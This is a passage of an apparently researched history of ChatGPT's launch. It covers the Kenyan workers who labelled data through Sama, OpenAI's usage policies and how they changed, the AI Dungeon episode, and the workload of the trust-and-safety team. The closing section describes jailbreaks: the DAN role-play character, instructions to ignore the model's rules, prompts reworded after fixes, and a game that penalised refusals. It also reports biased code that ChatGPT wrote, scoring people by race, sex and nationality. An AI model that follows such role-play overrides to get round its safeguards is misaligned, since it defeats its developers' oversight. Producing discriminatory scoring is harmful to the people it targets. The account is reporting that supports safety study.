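Perrigo thought much of the text came from the internet, and he traced that story to an erotica site. But *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Hao's book, reports that Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the sexual content team, reviewed text that language models had written. Both accounts are plausible, since Markov and colleagues used both kinds of text.

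Sama disputed much of what the workers said about their conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for speed and accuracy. They took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, although that figure may be before tax.

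OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover its premises and equipment, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. These costs explain some of the gap, but Sama did not say which jobs paid the higher wages it had quoted.

The workload is harder to establish. Deck, following Hao, reported that Okinyi had to review 15,000 pieces of content a month. At 22 working days a month, that is about 680 a day, far more than even the other workers reported. His pieces may have been shorter, or the figure may describe a team's target. Deck also reported that Okinyi earned less than $13 a day, which closely matches the hourly rates Perrigo found.

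All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. One described recurring visions after reading about a child witnessing sexual abuse, and called the experience "torture". Okinyi became depressed. His trauma contributed to his wife's decision to leave him, Deck reported.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse any task without penalty and would see only a limited amount of explicit material. Markov and colleagues had similarly written in August 2022 that counsellors vetted all labellers beforehand, and that labellers could get mental health support and leave the work at any time.

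Four interviews are too few to show how all three dozen workers fared. But the workers interviewed complained that pressure to label more text left little time for counselling, and a contractual right to counselling does not solve that problem. OpenAI chose the material and depended on the labels, so it had good reason to check whether the support worked in practice.

### How the contract ended

Sama stopped working for OpenAI eight months early, delivering its last labels in March 2022. The companies and the workers gave different reasons.

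In February, Sama had begun a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. Sama delivered 1,400 images, some of which were classed as child sexual abuse in a billing document. Sama said it ended the pilot and cancelled its other OpenAI projects because OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

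The workers said their managers had given another reason, the bad publicity from a TIME investigation into Sama's treatment of people who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi. TIME published the investigation on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". A Sama spokesperson later said the company had wanted to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ChatGPT content moderators decry toll of AI model training*. All of these reasons may have played a part, since the image project and the bad publicity came in the same month.

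Ending the contract spared the workers further exposure but cost them money. Sama moved most of them to work that did not include the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the labelling "was a way to provide for our families".

### What followed for the workers

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. In his documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Richard Mathenge traces the union to conditions at Sama.

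Two months later, former ChatGPT labellers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama, alleging exploitation and underpayment (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). There were four petitioners, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*. They also asked for an investigation of the labour ministry, for a law regulating the outsourcing of dangerous technology work, and for existing laws to treat exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

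Sama denied offering too little psychological support. OpenAI acknowledged that the labelling was "challenging work", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. It is unclear whether parliament ever investigated.

The main court cases against Sama concern its Facebook moderators, not the people who labelled text for OpenAI. They still matter to the labellers because they test whether a technology company is responsible for a contractor's workers. A Kenyan court ruled in February 2023 that Meta could be sued there, and Meta lost its appeal in September 2024, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. A judge was due to rule on two of the cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya court postpones ruling in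 two cases against Meta*).

Sama then lost its contract with Meta. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that the company was closing down and selling its assets.

Eight days later, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation for data workers and tighter rules on outsourcing. The group argued that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work. That problem is more pressing for OpenAI's former labellers now that the contractor OpenAI held responsible for their pay and mental health care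 is being liquidated.

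## Usage policies: from vetted developers to open sign-up

The moderation filter could detect only the kinds of text OpenAI had trained it to recognise, not whether someone was using a harmless-looking paragraph for a spam business or an election campaign. To address such uses, OpenAI relied on written rules and on knowing its customers, an approach it had designed for companies that built software on its models.

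### How OpenAI controlled developers

In its March 2022 post on lessons from its first two years of selling access to language models, OpenAI described how it managed its customers. Eight people wrote the post, including Agarwal, Leike and Steven Adler, who had led the company's product safety team.

The waiting list and application reviews controlled who got access and what they could build. Two other limits restricted how much text a customer could produce. A token quota capped total tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A rate limit capped how many requests a customer could send in a given time, which made bulk spam harder. Some customers liked this limit because it kept their bills down.

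OpenAI tested riskier uses in pilots. When developers wanted the models to write long articles, it first worked with a few customers to find out when this was safe.

OpenAI acknowledged in the post that it had built its rules and detection tools around the dangers it expected, mainly misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, so it was less prepared for the medical spam and racist role-play it later found. It had responded slowly to some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. It had also filtered GPT-3's training text less strictly than it might have, because staff first thought of the model as an internal research project, not a product. Eight months later OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", although by then it had trained the model to refuse some requests.

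### The text game that became sexual

The post mentions erotic content only briefly, as a type of output that OpenAI had found correlated with misuse. That remark stemmed from a crisis in 2021 over AI Dungeon, a game made by the Utah start-up Latitude. Players typed what their character did or said, and a language model continued the story.

Latitude added GPT-3 to the game in July 2020, and OpenAI advertised the result as an example of what its technology could do. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that the game attracted more than 20,000 players a day. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

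In the spring of 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were generating sexual stories about children. Adler described the discovery in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, recalling that the stories also included violent abductions and that either the player or the model might introduce the sexual material. In an interview quoted in GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*, he said that "an uncomfortable amount" of the traffic had turned into sexual fantasies.

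Adler wrote that one analysis had found more than 30% of players' conversations to be "explicitly lewd". He may have meant a count by a player who had found a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories. According to WIRED, that player examined 188,000 adventures from four days in April and found that 31% contained words suggesting sexual content. Matching words is a rough method, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

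Latitude's and OpenAI's accounts differ on who noticed the stories first. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude wrote that it learned of them early in 2021 and raised them with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to ban depictions of child sexual exploitation and gave Latitude a short deadline to build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's. Latitude agreed with the ban but thought OpenAI's filter was too strict for an adventure game because it would have blocked sex and fantasy violence.

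So Latitude built its own filter in a hurry. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. The system also automatically banned some people by mistake, and some of the banned players had not written the offending text. Latitude's staff read players' private stories to satisfy OpenAI, until protests led Latitude to stop in August 2021. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude said OpenAI's base model contained some too.

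After months of debate, Adler wrote, OpenAI went beyond banning sexual content about children and prohibited all erotic uses of its models. He did not give a date, but on 15 November 2021 OpenAI added a section of "Content guidelines" to its rules. That week the technology site ITPro, quoted by the First Amendment Coalition, reported that OpenAI prohibited projects that let people knowingly generate sexually explicit, political, violent or hateful material.

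According to Adler, the team was worried about how strongly some users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself, and it had no tools to manage the risk to people with mental health problems. He was writing in late 2025, when ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users was already a public controversy, which may have affected his memory. WIRED's 2021 report and Latitude's account are about the stories involving children and do not mention attachment. If Adler remembers correctly, OpenAI knew more than a year before it released ChatGPT that people could form intense attachments to a conversational model.

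AI Dungeon also shows that having a developer between OpenAI and the users made misuse easier for OpenAI to handle but did not prevent it. OpenAI could contact one company, Latitude, and threaten to cut it off, and Latitude had to write the filter, read the stories and face the angry players. But OpenAI, which knew Latitude well and had waived its own filters for the company, did not discover what players were doing until the spring after the game adopted GPT-3.

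### The end of application review

OpenAI had stopped reviewing developers' applications in advance by the time it released ChatGPT. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records how this happened:

- **26 February 2021:** OpenAI clarifies that developers may not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts.
- **7 June 2022:** It sorts applications into categories, each with its own requirements.
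- **25 October 2022:** It lets developers who comply with the policies go ahead as soon as they have submitted an application, without waiting for approval.
- **9 November 2022:** It no longer requires developers to register their applications. It will look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

The last change came three weeks before ChatGPT opened and about a week before staff reportedly received the order to prepare the launch. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made the change to clear the way for ChatGPT. It had ended the waiting list a year earlier, after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

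Just before the launch, OpenAI had replaced advance approval with a system that depended on noticing violations afterwards. It then added a million users in five days. A company that wanted to require advance approval could still do so. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* forbids customers who get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud from going beyond the uses they declared when they applied.

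### The rules in force on 30 November 2022

OpenAI did not revise its usage policies between 9 November 2022 and 15 February 2023, so ChatGPT launched under the November version. That version consisted of a use case policy, which covered the kinds of product developers could build, and a content policy, which covered the text the models could produce.

The content policy was based on the November 2021 guidelines, which banned nine kinds of content. An archived copy of OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy*, from when the company still reviewed applications, lists political campaigns, adult content, spam, hateful content and incitement to violence among its examples of subjects that broke the content policy.

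OpenAI had written these rules mainly for developers. A person who asks ChatGPT for a limerick has no application to register or use case to classify. The sharing policy was easier for individuals to follow, since it let them post the model's output on social media if they checked it first, put their name to it and made clear that an AI had generated it.

The company had already written simpler rules for the public. A collection of its help articles, hosted on Hugging Face, includes the content policy for DALL·E 2, which told users not to make images that were "not G-rated" or could cause harm. The policy listed eleven subjects to avoid and briefly explained each in plain words. "Harassment", for instance, meant mocking, threatening or bullying someone. DALL·E 2 also had automatic suspensions, which staff checked afterwards, and a way to appeal.

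There is thin evidence, from one Reddit post, that OpenAI was sending private ChatGPT users a notice it had prepared for developers. In the message the user posted, which the cryptocurrency news site AMBCrypto reproduced, OpenAI accused "you or a member of your organization" of misusing the API and cut off access for "the organization Personal".

Most users probably never read the rules but encountered them when ChatGPT refused a request. OpenAI's instructions to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers overlapped with much of its content policy. According to a Verge report republished by TechYes, the raters' list of inappropriate content included harassment, encouragement of self-harm, sexually arousing material and attempts to sway politics. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many AI developers similarly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)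 to make their models less likely to violate the developers' policies.

Training works less well for rules about how people use a text. A model can learn to recognise a sexual story from its words, but a fundraising letter for a candidate looks much like one for an animal shelter, and a single spam email looks like ordinary advertising. A developer who applied to build a campaign tool would have had to describe it to OpenAI, while a ChatGPT user could ask for a candidate's fundraising letter without explaining its purpose.

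### Opening an account

ChatGPT users needed an OpenAI account, and at launch they probably had to confirm a mobile phone number to get one. A later help article in the Hugging Face collection says that phone verification is "no longer required" for new accounts or for ChatGPT, so OpenAI must have required it earlier. OpenAI allowed at most three accounts per number and refused landlines and internet phone numbers, which it associated with fraud. Phone verification made it slower to open hundreds of accounts, but it gave OpenAI almost no information about what the phone's owner intended to do.

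The age rule was even weaker. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March, required users to be at least 13, to have permission from a parent or guardian if they were under 18, and to give accurate information when they registered. The terms described no way of checking age or parental permission, so a ten-year-old with a phone could sign up despite the rule. The terms in force on launch day may have set a different age. Italy's data protection authority demanded age checks when it acted against ChatGPT at the end of March.

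Like the usage policies, the terms were an awkward fit for the public. Anyone who used the service to process personal data had to provide "legally adequate privacy notices" and obtain the necessary consents. This is normal for a company that runs a customer database, but read literally, it could also apply to someone who pasted in a friend's message to ask for help with a reply.

The terms also forbade users from presenting the model's output as a person's work. Students had been using ChatGPT to do their homework since its first day, and OpenAI could not see what they handed in.

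### Controls that depended on the developer

The table compares OpenAI's controls on developers with what it had for ChatGPT's users at launch.

| Control | API developers | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Ended in November 2021 | None |
| Statement of purpose | Ended on 9 November 2022 | None |
| Trial with a small group | Pilots of risky uses | Beta testers, then everyone at once |
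| Limits on volume | Quotas and rate limits for each customer | Possible for each account, but with no planned limit on accounts |
| Limits set by the product's maker | The developer could restrict topics, length and audience | Only OpenAI could set them |
| Content rules | Written policy | Written policy and trained refusals |
| Detecting violations | Automated and manual | Automated and manual |

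Volume limits are only partly useful under open sign-up. They still work against someone trying to produce thousands of spam messages from one account, but they do little to limit the total. If a million accounts may each send 50 messages a day, OpenAI could have to monitor 50 million messages a day without anyone exceeding a limit.

The threat of losing access also weakened. Latitude built and tested a filter in a rush because OpenAI could have shut down its game. A person who lost a free ChatGPT account lost some saved conversations and could perhaps open another with a different email address. OpenAI could still suspend users who broke its rules, but it first had to find them, and its tools and staff were not ready to do that among so many users.

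OpenAI could enforce its content rules most easily, because it could build them into both the model and the filter. Its rules about purpose were the hardest to enforce. They had depended on someone telling OpenAI what a product was for, and the company had stopped requiring that of developers three weeks before ChatGPT's launch.

### How the rules have changed since

OpenAI first rewrote the policies on 15 February 2023, eleven weeks after the launch. It merged the use case and content policies into one document and gave more detail on what it prohibited in high-risk industries. The new *Usage policies* put the disallowed uses in one list, which included adult content, dating apps and political campaigning. But the wording was still aimed at people building products with the API.

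Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* dated an explicit ban on political campaigning to March 2023. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for that month, and developers had been under such a ban since November 2021, so any March change was probably a clarification. Engadget also described a Washington Post investigation that found users could still easily get ChatGPT to break the rule. This is to be expected, because the rule depends on the user's purpose, which the model doesn't know.

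In October 2025 OpenAI adopted one set of policies for all its products. Earlier that month it had announced that it would allow erotic content for verified adults, reversing the 2021 decision. Altman told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The October 2025 policy and the current one, in force since 20 November 2026, have no general ban on adult content, but both prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and any sexual content involving children.

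The current policy also distinguishes more clearly between people who use a model and people who build products with it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. A reader might have wondered whether asking ChatGPT about a rash broke that rule. In the 2026 version, the rule applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others.

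The policies now have a section on young people, which prohibits, among other things, promoting unhealthy diets to minors and engaging in sexual roleplay with them. They also prohibit users from circumventing OpenAI's safeguards or carrying out "unsolicited safety testing". When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI offered prizes to members of the public who reported the chatbot's faults.

OpenAI enforces the policies with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and human review, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). It also again requires advance approval for a few kinds of customer: police forces, intelligence agencies and other national security users, and any company whose service gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models.

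## The trust-and-safety team and its workload

OpenAI needed people to find violations after they happened, investigate abuse, and close accounts. They worked under Dave Willner, who became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety in February 2022.

### Dave Willner's job

Willner had spent most of his career writing rules for very large websites. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dave Willner*, he started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords. He then joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. Later he built the community policy team at Airbnb. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he consulted for OpenAI before taking charge of trust and safety there.

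Others at OpenAI had done this kind of work before he arrived. Adler's product safety team had handled the AI Dungeon crisis in 2021, for example.

In 2023 Willner discussed the job on a podcast run by the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on the safety of online services. Todor Markov, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on the moderation filter, joined him. The episode's page, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, describes Markov as a researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also includes a joke that "T&S" sometimes stands for "Tradeoffs and Sadness".

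In the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, co-host Sahar Massachi was struck by how closely the team's work resembled trust-and-safety work at a social network. Staff weighed competing aims, checked quality and planned for users who would try to get round the rules. Some of the work was urgent and unglamorous, such as stopping DALL·E from producing pictures of genitals on the day it launched.

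Massachi also came to think that the problem was less about bad text than about bad behaviour and the people behind it. For example, a scam network that OpenAI described years later in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* used OpenAI's models to invent people for dating sites, translate messages to victims and draft announcements to the network's own staff. Once a victim trusted the invented person, the scammers proposed a fake investment. An investigator who can see everything an account has written is much more likely to spot this than a filter that scores one passage at a time.

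### How small the team was

Most of the public evidence that this team was too small comes from Karen Hao, first in the Atlantic article she wrote with Charlie Warzel in November 2023 and then in *Empire of AI*. They interviewed ten current and former employees for the article, according to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). Most of her sources on the subject are unnamed, so readers can't tell how close each one was to the team. The book also includes little of OpenAI's side because the company did not cooperate with it.

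The size of the team is uncertain. Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026), a second-hand account of Hao's reporting, puts it at "barely a dozen people" when ChatGPT took off. The relevant passage of the Atlantic article, which the internet user sculd reposted in *Safety and Research were Sacrificed for Profit under Altman*, refers only to "an already small trust-and-safety staff". A long summary of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki describes the same overload without a headcount. A dozen is plausible as a rough estimate.

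Twelve people would have been about 4% of OpenAI's staff of roughly 300, which was not obviously too few for a company of its size. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI, said in 2023 that the engineering team had 30 people when ChatGPT launched, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers. If OpenAI also had a dozen trust-and-safety staff, it was taking abuse fairly seriously.

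Five days after ChatGPT's launch, the trust-and-safety team had one member for every 83,000 people who had tried the chatbot. By the end of January 2023, it had one for every 2.5 million users, based on the lower estimate of 30 million users.

### Monitoring, bans and fraud

Hao and Warzel reported that the team also lacked basic tools. OpenAI's traffic-monitoring program failed repeatedly as the number of users rose, and even when it worked, it gave employees only limited information about what people were doing. Safety staff also struggled to build a function to automatically ban users who repeatedly abused ChatGPT.

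The two gaps made each other worse. Staff who can't see that fifty bad requests came from one person will treat them as fifty separate problems. If they spot the pattern but have to close each account by hand, someone who opens new accounts quickly can stay ahead of them.

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, and in March it offered the chatbot's model to developers and launched GPT-4. Hao and Warzel's sources said the monitoring program could not clearly show which traffic came from which product, so abuse became harder to trace.

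Fraud grew at the same time. New API accounts came with a small free credit, and people opened accounts in bulk to collect it. OpenAI's phone checks should have limited this, but the security company Checkmarx found a flaw that let one person claim the credit as often as they liked. The fraud cost OpenAI money and weakened its bans, since a banned user could come back under a new name.

Managers moved trust-and-safety employees from work on other kinds of abuse to the fraud. According to the passage that sculd reposted, some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain, and people learned of colleagues' firings only when the names disappeared from Slack. Burnout, departures and reorganisation then weakened the team further, according to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki.

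OpenAI had good reasons to put fraud first, but a dozen people could not take on a large new problem without neglecting something else. Neither Hao's accounts nor OpenAI's publications seem to identify which kinds of abuse received less attention that spring.

The engineers who might have built better tools were busy keeping the website running. Soon after the launch, a Gizmodo reporter logged out because ChatGPT was responding badly. When he tried to log back in, he found a notice asking users to "hang tight" while OpenAI added capacity. Nearly a year later, on 8 November 2023, OpenAI reported outages in *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) and attributed them to a traffic pattern resembling a DDoS attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it fails. Defending against such attacks takes some of the same skills as detecting abusive accounts, so both jobs probably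 needed the same few people.

### What twelve people could review

The earlier example of the moderation filter gives a rough idea of the workload. The filter flags 14,450 of a million messages a day, 4,500 of them correctly. If twelve people each checked 300 flags a day, they would have about a minute and a half for each flag in an eight-hour day with no breaks or meetings.

Together they can check 3,600 flags, or a quarter of the total. The other 10,850 wait until the next day, when another 14,450 arrive. The number of reviewers needed to keep up is

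$$n = \frac{7F}{5r}$$

- $n$ is the number of reviewers.
- $F$ is the number of flags a day, here 14,450.
- $r$ is the number of flags that one reviewer checks in a working day, here 300.
- $7/5$ allows for the fact that flags arrive seven days a week and people work five.

The answer is 68 people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. The example also overstates OpenAI's capacity to review flags, because it assumes that all twelve people read them all day. Willner's team had to write policies, investigate fraud and prepare for new products as well.

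A company in this position can flag fewer messages. The next table compares the filter's original threshold with the higher one from the same example, assuming the twelve reviewers choose flagged messages at random.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 14,450 | 5,490 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Flags that twelve people can check | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Violations they find | about 1,120 | about 2,300 |
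| Share of all 5,000 violations | 22% | 46% |

With the less sensitive filter, the same twelve people find twice as many violations because they waste less time on harmless messages. So a team's size affects how sensitive its filter can usefully be. Reviewers could do better still by starting with the most severe categories, such as sexual content involving children.

The example also shows why an automatic ban would have been useful. If half of the 4,500 correct flags came from persistent abusers who each triggered 18 a day, only 125 people would account for those 2,250 flags. A tool that grouped flags by account would let staff deal with them by making 125 decisions.

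But such a tool is harder to build than it sounds. A simple rule might close any account after three flags. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day sends 1,500 in a month, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag about 15 of them. The rule would ban some of ChatGPT's most active users within a week or two. Even at the higher threshold, where the filter wrongly flags 0.2%, that person would collect about three flags in the month. OpenAI would have needed to allow for how much each person wrote, weigh serious violations more heavily, and give people a way to appeal. These take time to design, and appeals create more work for staff.

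OpenAI has not published its real numbers, and it may never have intended anyone to check every flag.

### The argument over hiring

OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how many people to hire. In Hao's account, which the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki follows, managers pleaded for more staff because their teams were burning out, but Altman feared that growing too quickly would make the company bureaucratic and dilute its culture. Hao reports that Altman wanted to add about 100 people, other executives wanted about 500, and they settled on 250 to 300. The compromise did not last long, and OpenAI was soon hiring fast enough to change the company.

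Like Altman, Morikawa wanted to stay lean. He said his engineers had been "trying to stay small for as long as possible" to keep a scrappy culture in which people got things done, and he thought it helped to have people who could move to whichever part of the system was causing trouble. This is a reasonable way to run an engineering team, but it suits abuse work less well, because much of that work is reading individual cases, and a talented generalist reads them about as fast as anyone else.

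The hiring figures cover the whole company and don't show how many new people would have worked on abuse. If trust and safety had kept its 4% share, 250 to 300 hires would have added 10 to 12 people and roughly doubled the team. In the example above, 24 reviewers could check about half of the daily flags. Even the 500 hires that other executives wanted would have added only 20 people, for a team of 32. To catch up, OpenAI would have had to give trust and safety a larger share of its staff or build tools that reduced the work.

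### Who else worked on safety

Willner's team was only part of OpenAI's safety effort. The filter and the model's trained refusals handled many requests before any employee saw them. Markov was a researcher, and the people who trained ChatGPT to refuse requests worked on other teams. Massachi considered AI alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, to be broadly the same kind of job as trust and safety. By that standard, OpenAI had many more than a dozen people protecting users.

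This is a fair objection to anyone who treats twelve as the size of OpenAI's whole safety staff, but the trust-and-safety team was still understaffed. Better training reduces harmful answers, but staff still have to find spammers whose requests all look harmless. According to the Atlantic article, many alignment researchers were also uneasy about how quickly OpenAI launched GPT-4 and put it into other products, and thought their own safety work had been insufficient.

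OpenAI also used contractors. The Kenyan labellers had stopped work eight months before the launch, but Albergotti's source said in December 2022 that people outside the company were helping to monitor content. If there were many of them, OpenAI could review far more content than its own staff could. Contractors can apply clear instructions to individual messages but are less able to change a policy or build a missing tool. Hao and Warzel's sources complained most about shortages in those two areas.

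The best defence of OpenAI is that almost no company hires in advance for growth so far beyond its expectations. The highest bet among staff was 100,000 users in the first week, and within two months ChatGPT had at least 30 million. A start-up that hired enough moderators for that many users before every experimental release would run out of money, since most experiments fail. Experienced investigators also take months to find and train, so OpenAI could not have built a full team by Christmas even if it had decided to in early December.

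That is a good explanation for December. It works less well for March, when OpenAI had known for three months that it had a mass audience. It could not hire a large team in that time, but it controlled its release schedule, and it launched three major products while the team was still short of staff and tools. Slowing down would have meant giving up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. Safety teams pushed to slow down, according to Hao and Warzel, while the product side wanted to build on ChatGPT's momentum.

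### After Willner

Willner announced on 20 July 2023 that he was leaving the post after about a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*. He gave family reasons. In his farewell message, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*, he wrote that OpenAI and his children were both in a "high-intensity phase". He planned to spend the summer teaching his children to swim and ride bikes.

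The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI at the time, but Willner did not mention the investigation. His explanation for stepping down is believable and consistent with reports of an overworked team. Murati took over temporarily, and Willner stayed on as an adviser until the end of the year, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down* (2023).

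In August, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could replace tens of thousands of human moderators and be nearly as accurate, The Verge reported. OpenAI was promoting its own product, but even a modest version would help. In the earlier example, a second model that dismissed nine in ten false alarms and kept every correct flag would cut the number of flags to review each day from 14,450 to about 5,500.

OpenAI spent months looking for a new head of trust and safety and then seems to have given up. The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* reported this in the weeks after Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023, along with a wider reorganisation of how the company dealt with disinformation and offensive content. Several groups now share the work that Willner's team once did:

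- **Intelligence and Investigations** looks for organised misuse. OpenAI (2026) lists among its staff Ben Nimmo, who was the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns. Albert Zhang, a former think-tank analyst, concentrates on misuse from China.
- **Trust & Safety Operations** investigates difficult cases and applies the usage policies to them. A job advertisement from OpenAI places it within the customer support organisation.
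- **Fraud and verification analysts** check accounts, handle appeals and help design systems that score how risky an account is. OpenAI's *Fraud and Risk Analyst* advertises such a job in London and asks for at least five years' experience.
- **Safety Systems** works on the safety of the models. Its leader, Johannes Heidecke, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

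OpenAI has also become more open about enforcement. In early 2024, it began publishing reports on operations it had disrupted. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), it listed influence campaigns, child exploitation, scams, spam and cyberattacks among the abuses it targeted, and said its investigators also used AI. Its European transparency report for 2024 covers accounts it closed over content.

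The tools have improved too. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI describes systems that examine users' behaviour as well as their text, which its staff had struggled to do in early 2023. Newer methods include hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people work on trust and safety. The company had about 4,500 employees in 2026, and ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users that February. OpenAI would need nearly 11,000 trust-and-safety staff, more than twice its workforce, to match the ratio of one for every 83,000 users in ChatGPT's first week. It therefore has to leave most of the searching for misuse to software.

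In early 2025, some users were having long conversations with ChatGPT that fed delusions or distress. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Adler said staff had worried about users' emotional attachment to chatbots since 2021.

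In August 2025 OpenAI said that when its systems detected a user planning to hurt other people, they sent the conversation to "a small team" of trained reviewers, who could ban the account. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might also tell the police.

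## Jailbreaks, biased output and criminal misuse

Users began testing ChatGPT's refusals as soon as it launched. According to *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), the chatbot's rules were fairly easy to get round at first, and asking it to ignore them could be enough. Over the first ten weeks, to early February 2023, people got it to speak as characters with no rules, write programs that ranked people by race and sex, and help with simple malware.

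### Characters without rules

Most of the famous jailbreaks relied on role-play. The user described a character free of OpenAI's restrictions and asked ChatGPT to answer as that character. The best-known character, DAN, came from a 22-year-old college student who posted it on Reddit in December 2022. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) identified him only as Walker. He said he wanted to see whether the restrictions were as strict as they seemed.

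As DAN, ChatGPT commented on Hitler, blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination and predicted the minute when AI would escape human control. These responses showed that a few sentences of fiction could bypass refusals that OpenAI had spent months training, though much of the output was silly or offensive and little of it would have helped anyone commit a crime.

Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked on certain questions and suspected that OpenAI had intervened. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but Murati had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week, so it could have reacted that quickly. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the new versions like software releases. The fifth version, in February, added a game that penalised the character for refusing, and spread far beyond the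 original forum.

Jailbreaking ChatGPT was easier than preventing it, because users only had to rewrite a paragraph, while OpenAI had to change a model without making its other answers worse. OpenAI could also do little about the users themselves, because it was still struggling to build a tool that would automatically ban repeat abusers.

### Biased answers to plain requests

Steven Piantadosi, who runs a language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, got biased output from ChatGPT without using an invented character. On 4 December he posted on Twitter several short programs that he had asked it to write. The Intercept (2022) reported that one decided whether a person should be tortured and returned yes for anyone from North Korea, Syria or Iran. Alba (2022), in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, described another that accepted only white or Asian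 men as good scientists. A different user received song lyrics from ChatGPT suggesting that a woman in a lab coat was probably there to clean the floor.

Piantadosi was looking for bias, and real software developers wouldn't ask for code to decide who should be tortured, so The Intercept's reporter tried more realistic requests. When he asked for a way to identify risky air travellers, ChatGPT wrote code that gave people a higher score if they were Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, or had visited those countries. In its example, an American who had been to Syria and Iraq scored 3, and an invented Syrian called Ali Mohammad scored 4.

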